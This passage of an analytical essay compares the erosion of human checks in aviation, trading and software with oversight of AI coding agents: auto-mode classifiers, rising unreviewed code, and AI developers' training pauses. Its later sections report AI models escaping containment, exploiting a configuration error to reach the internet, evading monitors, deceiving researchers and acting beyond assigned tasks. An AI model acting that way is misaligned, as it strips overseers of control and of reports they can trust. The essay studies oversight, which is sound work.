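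In *Going solid* (2005), Cook and Rasmussen added a margin between the safety boundary and a line that an organisation sets for itself further inside. The organisation usually widens this margin at once after a painful, well-publicised accident. During quiet years, it tries crossing the line, nothing happens, and it gradually moves the line towards the boundary.

The brokerages followed this pattern closely. They stopped index arbitrage after frightening falls and resumed it when markets calmed down. Airlines, however, have kept the second pilot despite decades of pressure to save money, even as manual flying skill has faded in the same cockpits. Anyone can check how many pilots are on board, but the FAA did not track how many hours they flew by hand.

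An organisation can still remove a visible control, but it has to decide to do so, and others can ask for reasons. The third crew member was just as easy to count, and removing that person took open disputes, a strike and a presidential task force. This fits Rasmussen's preferred remedy, which was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people working near them. He thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than requiring a wide margin that cost pressure would erode.

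It can be hard to tell at the time whether an organisation is drifting towards danger or learning that it was too cautious because, as Cook and Rasmussen point out, only accidents show unambiguously where the safety boundary lies. Airlines that moved to two-person crews found that their old safety margin had been excessive, but an organisation that has merely been lucky will believe the same about its own.

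Drift is hard to measure directly, even in software, where almost everything is logged. Krasnovsky (2026) points out in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that many useful signals are shares of a total, and that common anomaly-detection methods can confuse a safe trade-off with a build-up of risk. Suppose a team spends 100 of its 500 weekly hours checking a system's work, then adds 500 weekly hours of unrelated work. The share spent on checking falls from 20% to 10%, although the team checks as much as before. Software also changes so often that a model of normal operation may be out of date before a rare accident can test it.

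### Bainbridge on what is left to the human

A control can fail while the person responsible for it is still at work. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who see people as unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

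Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, so alarms are needed to detect problems. An operator also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer makes them faster and with more information. To take over, the operator needs practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who has only been watching doesn't have time to do this in an emergency.

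She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which their successors won't have. A firm could therefore keep the same number of supervisors, with the same authority, and still have weaker oversight a generation later. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely get to practise on them. The buyers of the 737 MAX, however, had a financial reason to want less training.

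Bainbridge's remedy for some processes was to shut down automatically whenever stopping is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft in the air can't do that, so someone or something has to stabilise it. Whether a system can stop this way separates the cases better than how advanced its technology is. A metro train can stop, an exchange can pause trading, and a bot can put an odd invoice in a queue. In all three cases, the firm doesn't need a person ready to act within seconds. Being able to stop isn't enough to remove the operator, as most metro trains still have drivers. But if a system can't stop this way, the company has to keep a skilled person ready or build a machine that can handle every emergency.

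Bainbridge expected people to remain in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. The cases provide little support for this, though they hardly test it. Passengers ride driverless metros without much complaint, and few airline passengers have been able to choose between crew sizes. She also thought some operations would stay manual because automating them would cost more than it was worth. That fits London's deep tube lines and the small office jobs that O2 left to its staff.

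People may do useful work that isn't in their job description. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training and procedures, and says that designers treat variation in how people work as a fault even though systems depend on it. O2 learned this from its duplicate iPhone orders, and could write the missing rule only because the mistake was visible.

### How the choice of cases affects the comparison

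These nine well-known cases are not a random sample of automated products. Products that fail because buyers stay cautious leave few records. Suppose buyers reject half of 40 new products, and historians write about all 20 successes but only 4 of the failures. Caution would then appear to have given way in 20 of 24 cases, or 83%, when the true figure was 50%.

Credit scoring nearly disappeared this way. Only one of the 50 lenders that Fair, Isaac approached in 1958 replied. If that lender had also ignored the letter, the firm might have closed, and few people would now remember that lenders had once turned the idea down.

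A crash or a public boycott makes a case famous, whereas a firm that quietly keeps a clerk, or replaces one without trouble, attracts no attention. The nine cases probably include too many conflicts and accidents and too few failed products, so it is hard to say from them how often caution lasts.

The nine cases are also too few to separate the explanations. Five causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of those. Three of the cases concern trading and three concern cockpits, so they share regulators, unions and some firms. The causes also tend to occur together. Where a failure can kill hundreds of people, regulators hold the strongest vetoes, evidence accumulates slowly and the possible loss is greatest. Any of these could explain why cockpits still have a second pilot.

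Whether caution seems to have lasted also depends on when the cases are compared. In the early 1970s, when several airlines flew the 737 with a third crew member, the case would have looked like a success for caution, but ten years later it looked like a failure. EASA's delay on removing the second pilot has lasted less than two years, so it may be too early to judge.

A better test would select products from records made when vendors first offered them, before anyone knew which would succeed. Vendors' old catalogues and bids for public contracts could provide these records. Researchers would follow every product selected and record whether buyers asked for a human control, whether they later dropped it and, if so, what evidence they had at the time.

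## How far the cases carry over to AI agents

AI agents leave a better record of how people supervise them than most of the earlier products did, because the supplier's servers log what each user allows. So far the record comes mainly from programming, where many users and at least one firm have cut back on human checks within months. In some cases an automated check has replaced the human one and may work better.

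### How users' settings change with experience

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Its maker, the AI company Anthropic, originally set it to ask permission before each action, but users could switch on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

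Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The higher rate shows that experienced users pay attention, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a dangerous command.

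The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then slipped as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it.

These figures may exaggerate how much individual users change. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all of the 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who approve automatically is 40% among experienced users, although nobody has changed a setting. People whose work the agent destroyed may well have stopped using it. Some newcomers may also have kept manual approval only because it was the default.

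Besides Claude Code, Anthropic studied about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where checking each step takes longer. Anthropic had its own model classify the actions, and the company couldn't tell whether anyone reviewed the work later.

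### An automated check in place of the user's approval

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made a new "auto mode" the default for most individual users and small teams, so its agent no longer asks them to approve each action. Instead, a separate automated check, called a classifier, lets safe actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

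Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that users had been approving the agent's requests out of habit. They accepted 97% of requests to perform an action, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. A quarter of sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. The 97% alone is weak evidence of habit, since most of the requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

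The classifier missed only six of the commands that the testers caught, so using both checks would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier did alone. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose files are at risk. But that doesn't as easily explain why their catch rate fell during a session, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to only 5% after 50 or more requests, even though the later commands were no safer.

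Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

This looks like replacement, since Anthropic had tested the classifier for months before it changed the default. But it also stood to gain from agents that run for longer, and it reported that business customers in auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Unlike in the earlier cases, where a buyer or an operator decided when to drop a control, the supplier decided for every customer who had not chosen a setting. Anthropic let large companies opt in at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for a whole company, which gives IT departments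 the kind of veto they had over RPA.

### What happened to review at one software company

Large companies are adopting agents faster than small ones. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The figure for smaller companies stayed at 22%. Even in IT, the function where agents had spread furthest, only 12% of respondents were scaling them, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. These figures don't measure how closely firms supervise their agents.

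In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the firm's developers. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3 by April 2026. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

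The table turns the study's percentages into rough numbers, for every 100 changes the company made in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All code changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an automated system | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more code than before, but the amount nobody looked at had grown about ninefold. Amdahl's law predicts this bottleneck when writing code speeds up and reviewing it doesn't. Late in the period, the company began to let an automated system approve some changes.

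The quality measures did not get worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered faults, and that they could not count service failures or judge how hard the code would be to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, with no limit on spending for coding tools, and developers chose when to start using it.

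On this evidence, I'd call the change an erosion of caution at first, because people stopped reviewing some of the code before the company could know how that code would turn out. If the good record lasts, the company will have learned that it needed less human review, much as lenders did when they adopted scoring to save money and then looked at their defaults. The pressure came from a management target, though, and it isn't clear that any rival's success prompted it.

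### Pauses and reversals by AI developers in 2026

Developers of AI agents have sometimes restrained themselves too. They are suppliers rather than buyers, but their pauses resemble the brokerages' suspensions of index arbitrage in 1989, because in both cases a company gave up something profitable and could resume when it chose.

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Training had resumed by September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training again, this time for 11 days.

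OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and explained its reasons three weeks later. It had set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they found several ways out, including through previously unknown software flaws. The company said it had fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

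Bear Stearns returned to index arbitrage in 1989 without waiting for new safeguards, whereas OpenAI repaired specific faults and cut its models off from the internet. OpenAI's approach is closer to replacing a pause with a technical limit, but it designed the tests and judged the results itself. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

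In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Press reports said the model had disobeyed instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

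A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported OpenAI's claims that the model was more efficient, followed directions more closely in documents and spreadsheets, and beat Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work. None of these claims shows that the model stays within its authority when it acts on its own. The release therefore can't yet count as learning, though OpenAI may have test results that would show that it should.

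Holding back GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI's next Astra model by between two and seven weeks. Even a delay that short can be expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If OpenAI's sales follow the same pattern, a seven-week delay would use up about a quarter of the six months in which a model earns most of its money.

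In February 2026, before any particular pause was at issue, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That is close to the definition of erosion, because the condition depends on rivals' progress, not on whether development has become safer.

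Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the company's June proposal to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry does.

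A conditional offer to pause makes more sense for AI developers than it would have for Wall Street firms, where the temptation to cheat grew as more firms joined the suspension. An AI developer that pauses mainly fears losing customers to companies that carry on, and it loses fewer if they pause too. The offer depends on verification because the developer needs to know that they have paused.

### What agents share with credit scoring and trading

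The time and expense of switching explain why so many metro trains still have drivers, but they hardly apply to agents. RATP needed ten years to take the drivers off Line 1 in Paris, while a programmer can stop requiring approval for an agent's actions in a few seconds. The programmer can reinstate that requirement just as quickly, so restoring a control after an accident would be much easier than putting cabs back in metro trains.

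An agent can also usually stop and wait. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For the rest, nobody has to be ready to take over within seconds, as a pilot must. This makes it easier to remove the person, but also practical to keep one for the few actions that can't be undone.

The profit from loosening a control is much easier to see in programming, where a manager can count code changes every week, than in other work. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect of AI on earnings, the same share as a year earlier, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. A firm that insists on human approval may therefore not yet be losing much to its rivals in most kinds of work. I expect the pressure to loosen controls to grow first where output is easy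 to count, however risky the work is.

### Losses to outsiders

The strongest reason to expect AI agents to follow aviation is that their failures can harm people who never bought them. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If such harm grows, courts and regulators will have more reason to step in, even if buyers have no more reason to be careful.

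A hypothetical firm's AI agents take a million actions a year, and 20 of them do $200,000 of damage each, or $4 million in all. An automated check prevents 89% of the damage, leaving $440,000. An attentive reviewer who caught half of the rest would prevent another $220,000. At ten seconds per action and $60 an hour, the review would cost about $167,000, so it is worth doing. But if nine-tenths of the damage falls on outsiders, the reviewer saves the firm only $22,000, and the firm will drop the review. The firm would keep the reviewer only if a court made it pay for at least about three-quarters of the damage.

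Liability might make the developer cautious instead. In its IPO filing, Anthropic listed lawsuits over harm caused by its models among the risks to investors and warned that models could gain access to other companies' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These warnings don't show how much a court would award. But a developer that expected to pay damages would have a reason to keep default settings tight even if its customers preferred loose ones.

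Regulators have less control over agents than EASA has over cockpits. The European Union's AI Act will require that people can oversee and stop the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and consumer lending. That could keep a person involved in those fields, but it wouldn't cover most programming or office work. The Act also requires that oversight be possible, which is much harder to verify than the number of pilots on board. A user who approves 97% of an agent's requests would probably appear to be providing that oversight.

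### How to tell learning from erosion

Users of AI agents have probably loosened their oversight partly because they have learned how well the agents work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People who use an agent every day find out quickly whether it writes working code, so it makes sense that they would stop checking work that no longer needs it.

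But daily users learn mostly about common failures. Someone who has completed 750 sessions without a disaster can be 95% confident only that disasters happen in fewer than about one session in 250. A supplier with records of millions of sessions could measure much lower rates, if it recognised the disasters in them, and publish the rate for each model.

The evidence also goes out of date faster than it did in aviation. By 1981 airlines had flown jets with two-person crews for more than 14 years, but an agent's user may get a new model every few months. OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and then found that it didn't stay reliably within its instructions. Users could not have predicted that from a good record with the old model. A careful buyer would tighten the settings for each new model and loosen them as results came in, instead of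 trusting the brand and keeping the old permissions.

A serious and well-publicised accident would be a good test. If users restricted their agents' permissions afterwards and relaxed them within weeks, without any repair or new test, they would be repeating what the brokerages did. If they were learning from the accident, they would wait for evidence that the supplier had fixed the fault, and those still using the faulty version would keep the restrictions. Suppliers already have the data to track this, but they would need to follow the same users over time. Otherwise, if cautious users quit after the accident, the remaining users could appear to have become more trusting when they hadn't.

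Firms could run their own test without waiting for an accident. The company that He and colleagues studied could have experienced engineers examine a random sample of the code that no person had reviewed, and compare its rate of serious faults with the rate in code that people had reviewed. If the rates were similar, the company would have good reason to review less. If a company never takes such a sample while the unreviewed share keeps growing, it is probably reviewing less just to save time.

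The settings that large companies choose would show whether buyers can stay cautious without a rule that forces them to. Anthropic plans to make auto mode the default for these companies too, after notifying their administrators. If some go back to manual approval for payments or changes to live systems, and keep it for a year or more while competitors do without, their caution will have survived competition. The evidence would be stronger if they could show that their reviewers still caught planted errors. The equivalent at OpenAI would be to keep its models in training off the internet even after a rival had gained an advantage by letting its own models use it.
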